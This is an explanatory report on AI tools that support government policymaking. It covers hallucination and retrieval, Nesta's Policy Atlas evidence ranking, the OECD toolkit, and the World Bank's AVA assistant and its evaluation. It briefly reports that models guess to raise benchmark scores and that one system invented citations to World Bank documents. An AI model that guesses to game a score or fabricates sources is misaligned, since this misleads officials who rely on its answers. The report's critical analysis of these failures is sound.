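# AI decision-support systems for government policy: how they rank and track policies, and how far their recommendations can be trusted

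## What these systems do and how they are built

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person or public body then makes. Governments have long used such software to forecast tax revenue or flag suspect benefit claims. A newer kind uses language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to process thousands of laws, strategies, evaluations and research papers. It records what many countries have done about a problem and sometimes suggests or ranks options for what a government should do next.

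Language models are attractive mostly because they can search more text than a team could read. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes policymaking as handling information. Officials collect, interpret and combine information and draft text from it, and they have more documents than they can give their attention to.

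Two older tools, policy databases and economic models, did parts of this work. Research institutes and international bodies built the databases by hand, with coders or national officials filling in the same questionnaire for each country. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method is costly and hard to extend across countries. The databases also only record what governments did and don't predict a policy's effects. Economists have modelled whole economies as systems of equations since Jan Tinbergen did so for the Netherlands in 1936, and finance ministries and central banks now run such models on computers. These models predict the effects of policies represented in their equations, such as a change in a tax rate, but they rarely cover policies like a mentoring scheme for school leavers.

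Governments so far use AI more for office work than for choosing policies. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 31 of 36 member countries, which are mostly wealthy democracies, used AI in internal processes, while 13 used it to support policymaking. The share using it for policymaking rose only from 33% to 36% in two years. Fifteen countries used generative AI for reports or summaries that inform decisions. The figures cover 2023 and 2024, exclude Germany and the United States, and are probably lower than today's.

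Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, provide a cruder measure for the United States and China. They ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on about 3,000 public documents. The average share of text flagged rose from near zero in 2021 to about 7% in the Chinese sources and 5% in the American ones by 2026, with wide margins of error. The detector only assesses wording, so it can't show whether AI also shaped the analysis.

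Official counts also miss the AI that staff use on their own. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of public sector workers in which 65% of EU respondents had used generative AI at work, while 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Among those in legislation and governance, 57% had used some form of AI and 16% said their organisation had adopted it, though that group had only about fifty people. The respondents came from an online panel in March 2025 and do not represent the whole workforce.

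### Language models and retrieval

Suppose a labour ministry wants to know how to reduce youth unemployment. An official could simply type the question into a chatbot.

The language model behind the chatbot is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. As Fourie and colleagues explain, it splits the question into tokens (word fragments or symbols), calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore produce different answers. The model doesn't look anything up during this process. Its output is a plausible continuation of the text, and is true only where training has made the true continuation likely.

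*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) separates facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, from arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can't work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that a model that has completed only its first stage of training will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The effect of an apprenticeship trial in one province, reported in a single evaluation, is much the same kind of fact. Later training can reduce such errors, but most tests of models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who optimise for these tests end up with models that guess.

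How often this happens now depends on the model. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, which implies that it answered roughly 12% wrongly. The questions are hard because the testers removed those that had become too easy. Models can also avoid guessing. Of the questions that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon failed to get right, it answered only 4% wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the rest.

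In a system that uses retrieval, software searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question, often by converting the question and passages into lists of numbers and picking the closest matches. It then gives those passages to the model along with the question. The model can base its answer on the passages and cite them, so an official can check the answer against the sources.

The quality of the collection matters a great deal. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested this on an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. They put the same 287 questions to the system twice, once with a library of vetted articles and once with the open web. Reviewers judged that the web version addressed the question 91.5% of the time and the library version 48.5%. But they flagged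 at least one cited source, usually as untrustworthy, in 35% of the web answers they examined. The library version's failures were mostly abstentions, in which it lacked adequate sources and returned a notice saying so instead of an answer. Where the library did cover the question, its answers were about as accurate as those from the web. An instruction to prefer a list of trusted sites raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%.

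A citation can also point to a sound source that does not support the claim, so a working link is not enough for an official to rely on. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and compared each cited claim with the linked page. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of claims were supported by the page cited. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have newer successors, and another language model did the marking, after the researchers had calibrated it by hand.

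### One request, step by step

Even with good retrieval, one search and one answer are not enough for the ministry, which needs to know what dozens of countries tried, for whom and with what result. Designers therefore divide the work into a pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps in which each uses the output of the one before. Language models do some of the steps, and people or ordinary software do the others. In the table below, an intervention is a specific action a government could take to address a problem, such as a subsidy for employers who hire young people.

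| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The ministry's question | A definition: people aged 15 to 24 who want work, effects within three years | The officials who asked |
| Retrieval | Search terms from the definition | Several thousand laws, evaluations and studies | A researcher who knows the main works and can see if any are missing |
| Screening | Those documents | A few hundred relevant ones | A second reader who samples the rejects |
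| Extraction | Each relevant document | A table row: country, year, intervention, target group, reported effect | Anyone with the document open beside the row |
| Comparison | All the rows | Groups of similar interventions, with results by country | Specialists in those countries' labour markets |
| Prediction | The groups, plus data on the ministry's own country | An estimated effect at home | Statisticians who test the method on past cases |
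| Ranking | Estimates, costs, and weights for each goal | An ordered list of options | Whoever has the authority to set the weights |
| Drafting | The list and its sources | A briefing with a recommendation | An official who traces each claim back to its source |
| Sign-off | The briefing | A decision under somebody's name | Parliament, auditors, courts |

Framing the problem includes deciding at the start what counts as success. For example, official unemployment figures count only people who are looking for work, so a policy that keeps teenagers in school can lower the number of young unemployed people without creating any jobs. The ministry has to decide whether that is a success. For this step, the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, which helps governments with their policies on AI itself, uses a questionnaire about existing policies and priorities. An AI module then uses the replies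 to find examples from other countries.

Screening errors are hard to notice because normally nobody reads what the software rejected. Extraction is easier to check. Cole and colleagues used language models to fill in a policy survey from public web pages. They report 84% to 95% agreement for fields with fixed categories, such as the type of policy instrument or the target group. At 90% agreement, a row of ten such fields contains one disagreement on average. Wrong entries lead to error propagation, because comparison, prediction and ranking use them as if they were correct.

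Policies are hard to compare across countries because the same name can refer to different things. A German apprenticeship usually combines two to three and a half years of paid work with vocational school, while another country may use the word for a placement of a few months. Software that groups policies by label will put them together. The OECD's *Policy evaluation* does describe a large comparison, which covered more than 1,500 environmental policies in 41 countries and looked for combinations that had reduced emissions. *Policy evaluation* also describes most uses of AI in evaluating policies as experimental.

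In some systems, known as agentic workflows, the models choose what to search for next and when to stop. These systems are harder to check because the steps differ from one run to the next and findings may pass through several models, which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) calls a "telephone game". In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) argue that officials must monitor the process while it runs, because inspecting the result afterwards is no longer enough. They also note that a government that buys a general-purpose model shares control over the outcome with the model's developer and the company that hosts it.

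Accountability comes in at sign-off. It is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for each decision a model contributed to. But naming someone achieves little unless that person had the time and the means to check the earlier steps.

### Causal graphs and simulators

Some designers add a structured world model for the prediction step, an explicit representation of how a policy area works that software can use to estimate what an intervention would do. It comes in two main forms.

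A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. Its use is to separate what a policy does from the circumstances in which governments adopt it. Take an invented country in which half the regions have weak economies. Of the weak regions 80% pay a hiring subsidy, and of the strong ones 20%. Suppose the subsidy cuts the chance of high youth unemployment from 80% to 60% in a weak region and from 30% to 20% in a strong one. The raw records will make it look harmful: 52% of regions with the subsidy have high youth unemployment, against 40% of those without, simply because weak regions are the ones that pay it. A graph with arrows from "weak economy" to both "subsidy" and "unemployment" tells the analyst to correct for this. With $Y$ for high unemployment, $X$ for the subsidy and $Z$ for the state of the economy, the calculation is

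$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

The *do* means the analyst sets the subsidy for every region instead of observing which regions chose it. The result is 40% with the subsidy and 55% without it.

The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the arrows in the graph. *Econometric vs. Causal structure learning for time-series data* (2026) applied this method to COVID-19 data, using graphs that algorithms had learnt from the data. Some of these graphs contained no path of arrows between people's mobility and infections, so the estimated effect of a change in mobility was exactly zero. Arrows can also come from a language model. The Democritus system in *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) breaks a model's sentences into triples of subject, relation and object (for instance "hiring subsidies", "increase", "youth employment") and joins them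 into a graph. Each arrow in that graph records a causal claim the model produced, not a measured effect.

Developers fit a trained simulator to past records of policies, conditions and outcomes, so they don't have to draw the causal links by hand. The simulator then forecasts outcomes for a policy that the user enters. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, likens simulation of this general kind to a "digital twin" for policies. Developers can test a simulator by hiding the most recent years from it and comparing its forecasts with what happened, but this test is weaker evidence of accuracy for a policy unlike any in the records.

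### Four kinds of output

The ministry's briefing might end like this: "Country A pays half the wages of new employees under 25 for one year. Youth unemployment there fell from 18% to 14% over the next three years. The same subsidy would cut our rate by two points. We recommend it." All four sentences are worded with equal confidence, but they need very different kinds of support.

The law or the programme rules determine what the policy says, and anyone who knows the language can check by reading them.

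The statistics may be correct that unemployment fell from 18% to 14% after the subsidy, but it might have fallen anyway in a recovering economy. To determine whether the subsidy caused the fall, an evaluator has to compare eligible young people with similar ones who were not eligible, ideally with eligibility decided by lottery. Researchers use the term "evidence strength" for how well a study's design supports the claim that the intervention caused the outcome, and some tools rank policy options by it.

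External validity is whether an effect found in one place would hold in another. Even a perfect trial in Country A cannot establish this. If employers at home already hire most of the young people they can find, the subsidy will mainly pay for jobs that would have existed without it. Support for expecting the same effect elsewhere has to come from trials in several places, from knowledge of why the subsidy worked, or from a world model that has predicted other cases well.

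What the government should do depends on all of this and also on a choice of values. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that predictive accuracy is not the goal in public administration, because decisions must also reflect normative commitments. Suppose that for the same money one option would find work for 4,000 recent graduates, and another for 1,500 people who left school without qualifications. Further study of the two schemes can't rank them, because somebody has to decide how much more a job matters to one group than to the other. A pipeline that ranks the options contains such a weight, whether a minister chose it or a programmer left it at its default.

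## Policy Atlas: ranking policy options by strength of evidence

Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, spent two years comparing more than 30 obesity policies on their likely impact, cost and quality of evidence. This included a six-month systematic review, in which researchers look for every study on a question and assess them all by rules set in advance. Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking* presents Policy Atlas as an attempt to give any policy team such a comparison, on any subject, in a fraction of the time. The project began in June 2025 and had a working prototype by November, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI-powered tool for rapid evidence synthesis in policymaking*. By September 2026, roughly 100 people in UK government departments had tried it, and users had run more than 1,000 searches.

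Ranking was part of the plan for Policy Atlas from early on. After interviewing officials and former advisers, Nesta concluded that both policymakers short of time and analysts willing to take longer wanted a list of interventions ranked by impact and strength of evidence.

### From a question to a list of interventions

Suppose an official asks how other countries have helped households pay for heat pumps. A language model suggests narrower questions. The official picks some of them and can limit the search by period, country or type of study. Policy Atlas then searches OpenAlex, an open index of more than 400 million academic works, and Overton, a commercial database of more than 20 million documents from governments and think tanks.

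The language model GPT-4.1-mini screens the titles and abstracts for relevance. Other models extract the problems, interventions and outcomes covered in each document, using the full text where it is available. Policy Atlas groups similar interventions into themes, such as "low-interest loans", and scores the evidence for each theme. The official gets a summary, a table with links to the sources, and a chatbot that answers questions using the documents from the search.

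Both databases hold weak documents alongside strong ones, so the scoring matters a great deal. Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes the prototype, in which a language model rated each intervention from one to five on two scales. The evidence strength scale ran from anecdotes (one) to a robust randomised trial with a large sample (five). The "predicted impact" scale ran from speculative claims (one) to strong causal evidence (five).

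The impact scale was flawed because it measured how certain an effect was instead of how large it was. Suppose large trials show that one scheme raises youth employment by half a percentage point, while a think tank projects that another would raise it by ten points. The first scheme would score five for impact and the second would score one. A list ranked on both scales would count certainty twice and leave out the size of the effect. Policy Atlas now extracts effect sizes as a separate item, and Nesta plans a comparison of options that lists impact and evidence strength separately.

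The evidence scale failed in testing. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that the model handled the variety of documents poorly and gave inconsistent ratings, and that users couldn't tell how it had reached them. Three stars might stand for a small trial or a large survey, and an official who disagreed with the rating had nothing specific to dispute.

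Nesta therefore gave the model the narrower task of identifying what kind of document it is reading. GPT-5.2 reads the title and abstract and assigns a category, with a confidence score and a short explanation. Fixed rules then give the document its category's base score from an evidence hierarchy, which ranks study types by how well they usually support a causal claim. Systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which pool the numbers from several studies, get five stars, and expert opinion gets one. Nesta adapted the hierarchy from medicine and from the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, which criminologists devised to grade studies of crime prevention, and added categories for policy documents and qualitative research. The rules also lower the score for faults such as a small sample in a causal study.

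This makes a score easier to challenge, because an official can open a document labelled "systematic review" and see whether it is one. The label also determines which extraction instructions the system uses, since reviews report findings across many studies and need different instructions from single studies. A wrong label can therefore cause both a wrong score and a badly filled row in the table.

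Nesta tested the labelling on 90 documents that people had already categorised. GPT-5.2's labels matched theirs on 69 of the 90 (76.7%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 84%. Nesta also used these documents to choose among three models and two prompts, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Accuracy rose with each newer model in the test, though, so a rerun with one of GPT-5.2's successors might well score higher.

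The figure is a poor guide to how wrong the scores are. Confusing two neighbouring categories may barely change a document's score, while mistaking an opinion piece for a systematic review raises it from one star to five. Policy Atlas drops labels whose confidence score falls below a threshold, which helps only if wrong labels tend to have lower confidence scores. Agreement on labels also does not show that the final list resembles one that specialists would draw up. To test that more directly, Nesta planned to repeat some of its own systematic reviews with Policy Atlas and compare the results.

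### What an abstract leaves out

Abstracts often include a study's design, but they are much less likely to include the fact that a third of the participants dropped out, or that the comparison group differed from the treatment group at the start. A hierarchy of study types gives a badly run trial the same base score as a well-run one.

A Harvard project provides an estimate of the size of this problem. In *What makes research adoptable at scale?*, Spohn, Linos and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and manual checks to assess 15,995 documents from 27 research organisations and evidence clearinghouses, which collect and grade studies for policymakers. About 4,500 used a method suited to measuring cause and effect, such as a randomised trial. Only 2,206 of those also passed checks on how the researchers had carried out the study. The checks removed 945 because the method's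 assumptions probably did not hold, 983 because the sample was too small or its adequacy was unclear, and 368 because the setting was artificial or the participants were unrepresentative.

Policy Atlas penalises small samples, so it would lower the scores of some of the 983. The other two groups make up 29% of the studies with a suitable method, and most of those studies would presumably keep a high score. This comparison is rough because the two projects draw on different collections. Still, when Spohn and colleagues dropped their checks and judged studies by method alone, the number of programmes they counted as effective for some outcome rose from 115 to 295.

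Government reports can also be hard to classify by method. Tesseract Academy looked at 1,770 UK government evaluation publications and found that only 11% named a recognisable method in the title or description. Nineteen publications named a randomised design. A summary inside the report may give more detail, but a classifier that receives only a vague description can't reliably identify the method.

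Evidence is mixed on whether giving the model the whole document helps, partly because researchers have tested different tasks. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared models' ratings of 58 information science articles with those of human colleagues. The models matched the human scores about equally well from abstracts and from full texts, and ChatGPT tended to give higher scores from full texts without being more accurate. But those scores rated general research quality, not whether a trial's result can be believed.

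*ROBoto2* (2025) is closer to what Policy Atlas needs. It tested language models on risk of bias, the chance that faults in the conduct of a clinical trial distorted its result. Most models did better when they had more of the paper. But a pipeline working without human help rated 101 of 276 trials as high risk, while human raters gave that rating to 47. The researchers chose that pipeline's settings before they had found better ones. Reading the full text lets a model look for faults, but it can also find too many.

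Claims also tend to be stronger in abstracts than in the papers they summarise. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used an open OpenAI model to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six journals, including those on healthcare and sustainability, the claims were weaker in the discussion section than in the abstract. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference, so the problem may be smaller for policy research. The study used only one model and journals from one publisher.

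*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment on more than 500 unpublished papers, in which rewriting the abstract and other passages raised the scores from AI reviewers although the methods and results stayed the same. Nesta's newer method should be less affected by confident wording than the star ratings were, because the model only has to identify the study type, which doesn't depend on tone. Labels matter more with this method, so a loose literature survey with "systematic review" in its title could well get five stars.

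### From documents to themes

Policy Atlas gives each theme the highest score among the documents whose labels pass the confidence threshold. It then caps the score if, for example, the theme rests on a single study, small samples or very few documents.

Using the highest score avoids marking down a well-tested policy because it has attracted many opinion pieces, as an average would. But it also means one strong review can raise the rating of a theme whose other evidence is weak. For example, a theme on wage subsidies with a dozen think-tank reports and one systematic review would get five stars from the review unless a cap applied. The cap on single-study evidence might not apply, since a review covers several studies, and the dozen reports might be enough to avoid the cap for too few documents.

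A systematic review may be careful and still find that all the existing studies are poor. The standards that the OECD describes for assessing a body of evidence therefore consider the nature, extent and distribution of all the evidence as well as the review's methods. In an earlier survey of 18 British evidence frameworks, Nesta similarly distinguished frameworks that rate single evaluations from those that rate whole bodies of evidence. Policy Atlas starts from ratings of single evaluations and uses caps to approximate a rating of the whole body of evidence.

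A policy can also score highly without working. A theme can get five stars when its best review found no effect, or when one review was favourable but several trials found no effect. The official has to read the extracted outcomes to see whether the evidence supports the policy. Grading studies is a separate task from scoring how well past policies turned out, which a system called OPERA attempts for 116 countries.

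Spohn and colleagues called a programme effective for a given outcome only if at least two credible studies had examined it and more than half had found the desired effect. This rule produced 115 effective pairings of programme and outcome. Accepting a single study as enough raised the number to 1,421, while requiring three quarters of the studies to agree lowered it only to 109. For Policy Atlas, this suggests that the cap on single-study evidence affects the list far more than fine distinctions between study types.

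That cap works only if the software counts studies correctly. A working paper and its published version can look like two independent studies. Software can also group studies wrongly. The software that Spohn and colleagues used often separated similar interventions, such as text-message reminders for vaccinations and for benefits interviews. Splitting a theme understates the amount of evidence for it, and merging unlike policies overstates it. When the researchers checked their 142 candidate pairings by hand for such mistakes and for wrongly coded results, they kept only 65.

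### Whether an effect would hold elsewhere

Even if every label and count were right, the list could put the wrong policy first for the country using it. In a hypothetical example, a mentoring scheme for unemployed young people leads to 10 extra jobs per 100 participants in towns, where employers are close by, but only 2 in the countryside. A wage subsidy leads to 5 in both.

Researchers run an excellent trial of both in a country where 80% of participants live in towns. The ministry reading the results is in a country where 20% do. If $p$ is the share of participants in towns, the average effect of mentoring is

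$$10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p.$$

| | Study country, 80% urban | Ministry's country, 20% urban |
|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 |
| Wage subsidy | 5 | 5 |

Mentoring ranks first in the trial but second in the home jurisdiction. The order changes when the urban share falls below 37.5%, where $2 + 8p$ equals 5. The trial was free of mistakes, and a larger one would only have estimated 8.4 more precisely. The study still deserves its high score for evidence strength.

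The ministry could do this calculation itself if the study reported separate results for towns and countryside, but studies often don't. Spohn and colleagues checked each document for nine kinds of subgroup result, such as those by geography, income or gender, and found 12% of them on average. Pooling all the documents about the same programme raised the figure considerably, to 62% for the candidate list of effective programmes. By contrast, 97% of documents stated where the study took place. An official using the software can therefore usually find out which country a result came from, but often can't find out for whom the policy worked.

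Subgroup results are not always enough either. The figure of 10 for towns applies to the other country only if towns in both countries are alike in whatever makes mentoring work, such as the number of vacancies. Laws and politics can also matter, and the documents contained on average about 5% of the information that Spohn and colleagues looked for on each of these two topics.

Policy Atlas's users know about this problem. A former adviser to the Prime Minister told Nesta that a key challenge was relating a finding to the UK context. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that officials want to know whether the conditions that made a policy work are present in Britain. Nesta lists "transferability" as a planned feature. Another star rating would not help much, since the answer differs by country. A table of effects by place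 and group that showed where evidence was missing would let officials do the calculation above.

### What Nesta leaves to the user

Nesta accepts much of this criticism and has designed the tool so that users can overrule it. The interface shows each document's category and the model's explanation for it. The tool keeps lower-ranked evidence on the list because interviews with care workers, for example, may explain why a scheme failed when a trial can't. Nesta says specialists will always have to validate the results, and it has considered letting them add their own rankings or propose evidence to include or leave out. At an event in September 2026, Nesta said the aim was not to automate policymaking or replace human judgement.

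It also acknowledges that one hierarchy may not suit every field. A small study should score lower in education, where researchers often struggle to recruit enough schools, but perhaps not in adult social care if it aims to record people's experience of a service. A harder bias to correct is that ranking policies by evidence strength tends to favour small, testable measures over large reforms, because a text-message reminder is far easier to trial than a new national tax system.

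Showing the model's reasons helps officials catch a wrong label, but someone has to read the study to find a fault that the abstract left out. Judging by the pilots, careful users seem to do this. A research officer at the Department of Health and Social Care said that Policy Atlas had saved a lot of time finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing it took as long as before. Other users may have less time. One former adviser imagined using the tool two hours before a meeting, and someone in that position is likely to accept the order of the list without checking it.

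The OECD chose not to use such scores in its AI Policy Toolkit, which finds examples of other countries' AI policies. The Toolkit does not grade or rank the effectiveness of these examples, and the OECD says it does not evaluate, score or rank countries either. Governments consulted on the design had asked for guidance that did not judge their performance. The OECD also had little basis for grades, because most of the examples come from a database to which governments submit their own policies, and OECD staff do not vet these for effectiveness.

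The Toolkit uses three language models to check whether each candidate document addresses the policy in question. A document is accepted if at least two models classify it as relevant with high confidence. If the results are split or uncertain, an OECD analyst decides. The software then sorts the accepted documents by relevance, favouring the user's region and recent publications, and shows at most three from the region or ten from around the world. The OECD has not yet calibrated the three models against human judgements, so their accuracy is less well established than that of Nesta's classifier.

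An official who sees three examples will probably start with the top one, whatever the OECD intends by the order. Preferring examples from the same region is a crude way to account for external validity, since neighbouring countries may still be very different in some respects. Newer policies can be less useful as examples because they have had little time to show results. The Toolkit makes checking easy because it answers questions about one document at a time and displays the relevant page beside the answer. An official can verify what Chile's policy says in about a minute, but will have to look elsewhere to find out whether it worked.

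## AVA: a World Bank assistant that cites its sources or declines to answer

The World Bank, which lends to developing countries and studies their economies, built AVA (AI + Verified Analysis) for people who work on policy and development. AVA combines several documents in one answer, unlike the OECD's Toolkit, which answers questions about one document at a time. AVA cites a page for each factual claim and declines to answer when its library doesn't support an answer. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, describe the system and report on a five-month field study in 116 countries. They estimate that regular users saved 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week, but the study's data give much weaker support for that figure than its summary suggests.

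### How AVA builds an answer

AVA's library holds more than 4,000 World Bank reports. Software converts each one from PDF into text and splits it into small pieces, such as paragraphs and table cells. Each piece keeps a fixed identifier and its place in the report's hierarchy of sections and paragraphs. A second index lets AVA search by meaning across languages, so a question in French can match a passage in English.

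Suppose an official asks whether wage subsidies or training did more for young jobseekers in East Africa. Several language models, which the developers call agents, share the search:

- The query decomposer splits the question into smaller ones, for instance what each policy achieved and in which countries.
- The retrieval planner decides how to search for each part. Exact words work best for names and figures, and similarity of meaning works best for concepts.
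- The tree-walker starts from a promising passage and moves up to its section, follows a cross-reference, or jumps to a similar passage in another report. It stops when further steps add little.
- The drafting agent removes duplicates, ranks the passages and outlines an answer in which each claim is tied to its evidence.

The tree matters because a report may give a result in chapter three and its tiny sample size in an annex, which ordinary retrieval can easily miss.

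A version of GPT-4.1 then writes the answer, and a smaller model checks it sentence by sentence against the passages. The checker calculates two scores. Coverage is the share of claims that the passages directly support, so an answer with support for eight of its ten claims has 80% coverage. Agreement is how consistent independent sources are with each other. If either score is too low, or the evidence is too thin or contradictory, AVA declines to answer, explains what is missing, and suggests another wording or a related topic with better evidence.

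If the answer passes, the user can click a citation to open the report at the cited page, with the passage highlighted. This makes it hard for AVA to cite a report that doesn't exist, an error that has appeared in official documents. AVA runs its check after all the searching and drafting, which may or may not be the best time for it.

The check compares claims only with the library, so if a report overstates what a programme achieved, AVA can repeat the overstatement and cite it accurately. The agreement score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same institution published all the sources and several reports may repeat one estimate.

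### Who used it

The Bank recruited participants through newsletters and emails, and more than 95% of them worked outside it. Karnatak and colleagues matched 1,029 people to survey responses and interviewed 20 users. They count 2,259 registrants and 3,797 queries, or about 1.7 queries per registrant. Their paper also gives higher counts of 2,679 sign-ups and 7,088 queries, which is still fewer than three queries per sign-up. Of those who used AVA, 73% did so in a single session.

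In about 69% of queries, users asked AVA to explain a problem or find data on it. Another 22% were about designing a policy, and 9% were about evaluation. One user asked for a proposal for a master's thesis on improving Ghana's government. Only three of the 20 interviewees worked in government. The others included lecturers, charity staff, consultants and a doctoral student. The study is therefore better evidence of how a broad group of researchers tried AVA than of how ministries use it.

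### Whether it saved time

The study included a randomised trial. Of 2,764 people who had registered by then, 2,212 got access and 552 went on a waiting list. Both groups later estimated how many hours AI tools had saved them in the past week. They chose from ranges such as "1–3 hours", and the researchers analysed the bottom and the top of each range separately.

People offered AVA reported saving less time each week than people on the waiting list, by 0.6 hours on the low figures and 0.8 hours on the high ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Given the standard errors, an average benefit of more than about 15 minutes a week on the low figures, or 40 minutes on the high ones, is unlikely. Access also made no detectable difference to how many extra outputs people credited to AI.

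This result does not prove that AVA is useless. The survey asked about all AI tools, and 80% of people without AVA had used another AI service in the past week, compared with 24% of AVA's users. The trial therefore mostly compared AVA with rivals such as ChatGPT. AVA had only about 50 reports until 9 July 2025, 12 days before the final survey went out. Only 11% of the group with access completed that survey, compared with 22% of the waiting list, so the respondents in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

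The estimate of 2.4 to 3.9 hours comes from a comparison between people who returned to AVA and people who used it once. Since these groups may have differed from the start, Karnatak and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. It measures how much each group changed and subtracts one change from the other:

$$\text{effect} = (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}),$$

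where $R$ is the average for returning users and $S$ the average for single-session users. The published regression implies these averages for the low figures:

| Hours a week saved by AI tools | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning users | 5.50 | 4.57 | −0.93 |
| Single-session users | 4.95 | 2.18 | −2.77 |
| Difference | 0.55 | 2.39 | 1.84 |

Both groups reported saving less time after AVA arrived than before. The difference-in-differences estimate is positive only because the returning users' figure fell less. The 2.4 hours in the study's summary is the whole gap between the groups at the end, including the 0.55 hours that existed before anyone had used AVA. The difference-in-differences estimate is 1.8 hours using the low figures and 3.3 hours using the high figures, for which the final gap was 3.9 hours. Both estimates come from 160 survey responses, probably from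 about 80 people, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The method assumes that without AVA the two groups would have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful here because people chose whether to return. For example, a consultant who finishes a large report in June may have little to research in July, so she doesn't open AVA again and reports little time saved by any AI tool. A colleague with a July deadline uses AVA again and reports a lot of time saved. The difference would be counted as an effect of AVA even though it came from their workloads. The groups also differed from the start, as 45% of returning users already used AI several times a day, compared with 38% of the others.

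Four of the paper's six authors work for the Bank, the lead author did the work as an intern there, and another works for the vendor, Nouswise. They acknowledge that their backgrounds shaped the design and the evaluation, and they published the null result in full, but the paper's opening summary includes only the favourable estimate.

Even a solid estimate of time saved would not show whether policy improved, because an official could choose the wrong programme in an hour instead of a day. Nobody assessed the work that people produced with AVA.

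### What users did with citations and refusals

Of the 20 interviewees, 17 gave the citations the top score for usefulness. They checked only some of them, usually when a claim was surprising or contained a number. None reported a citation that didn't match its claim, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since people who check what surprises them tend to miss errors that look plausible. In a pop-up survey of 100 users, 65% found the citations relevant.

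Much of users' trust in AVA came from the Bank's name. A Nigerian government analyst said that with World Bank material she didn't have to worry that she hadn't done enough research. In the final survey, 82% of 118 users agreed that AVA's answers were "accurate and trustworthy". Karnatak and colleagues warn that people may stop checking a tool that is usually right.

AVA refused 40% to 70% of queries when its library held about 50 reports, but fewer than 10% after the library grew to more than 4,000. The developers report that they didn't change the evidence threshold. Most interviewees preferred a refusal to a guess, and some reworded the question until they got an answer. One interviewee found "I don't know" rude, and another said he would use Google if it kept happening. Strict refusals may therefore push users like him to a less reliable source. Karnatak and colleagues suggest that AVA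 should explain why it can't answer, name a type of tool that might, and write a better prompt for that tool.

A researcher in Malaysia treated AVA's refusals to answer as signs of gaps in research. That inference is risky, because a refusal means only that AVA found too little in the Bank's reports, and there may be plenty of evidence elsewhere.

Users disagreed about whether to disclose that AVA had helped them. Some thought that naming a tool based on World Bank reports would make their work more credible. A lecturer compared using AVA to having a secretary type a letter, which nobody would expect him to mention. Others would disclose it in academic writing but not in practical development work, and some thought disclosure was unnecessary once a person had checked the content. Official rules may not settle the matter, since the World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, based on a survey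 of 60 economies, found that staff were getting access to AI faster than governments were issuing guidance.

### Whether the answers were right

The field study did not measure the accuracy of AVA's answers. In a separate test, Karnatak and colleagues compared AVA with Google's NotebookLM and a version of Perplexity with web search turned off, using 92 questions and 300 Bank documents. Two language models scored the answers on eight qualities, including coherence, grammar and causal reasoning, but not factual accuracy. One model gave AVA an average of 8.35 out of 10, NotebookLM 7.71 and Perplexity 7.77. The other gave all three averages between 8.70 and 8.81.

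The systems differed more clearly in how often they declined to answer. AVA declined 11 of the 92 questions (about 12%), including all those unrelated to the documents, such as a request for a pizza recipe "from the policy files". NotebookLM declined about 3%. Perplexity declined none, and supplied a recipe with invented citations to World Bank documents. This shows that AVA can decline absurd questions. A harder test would use questions that the library almost answers, and count both wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.

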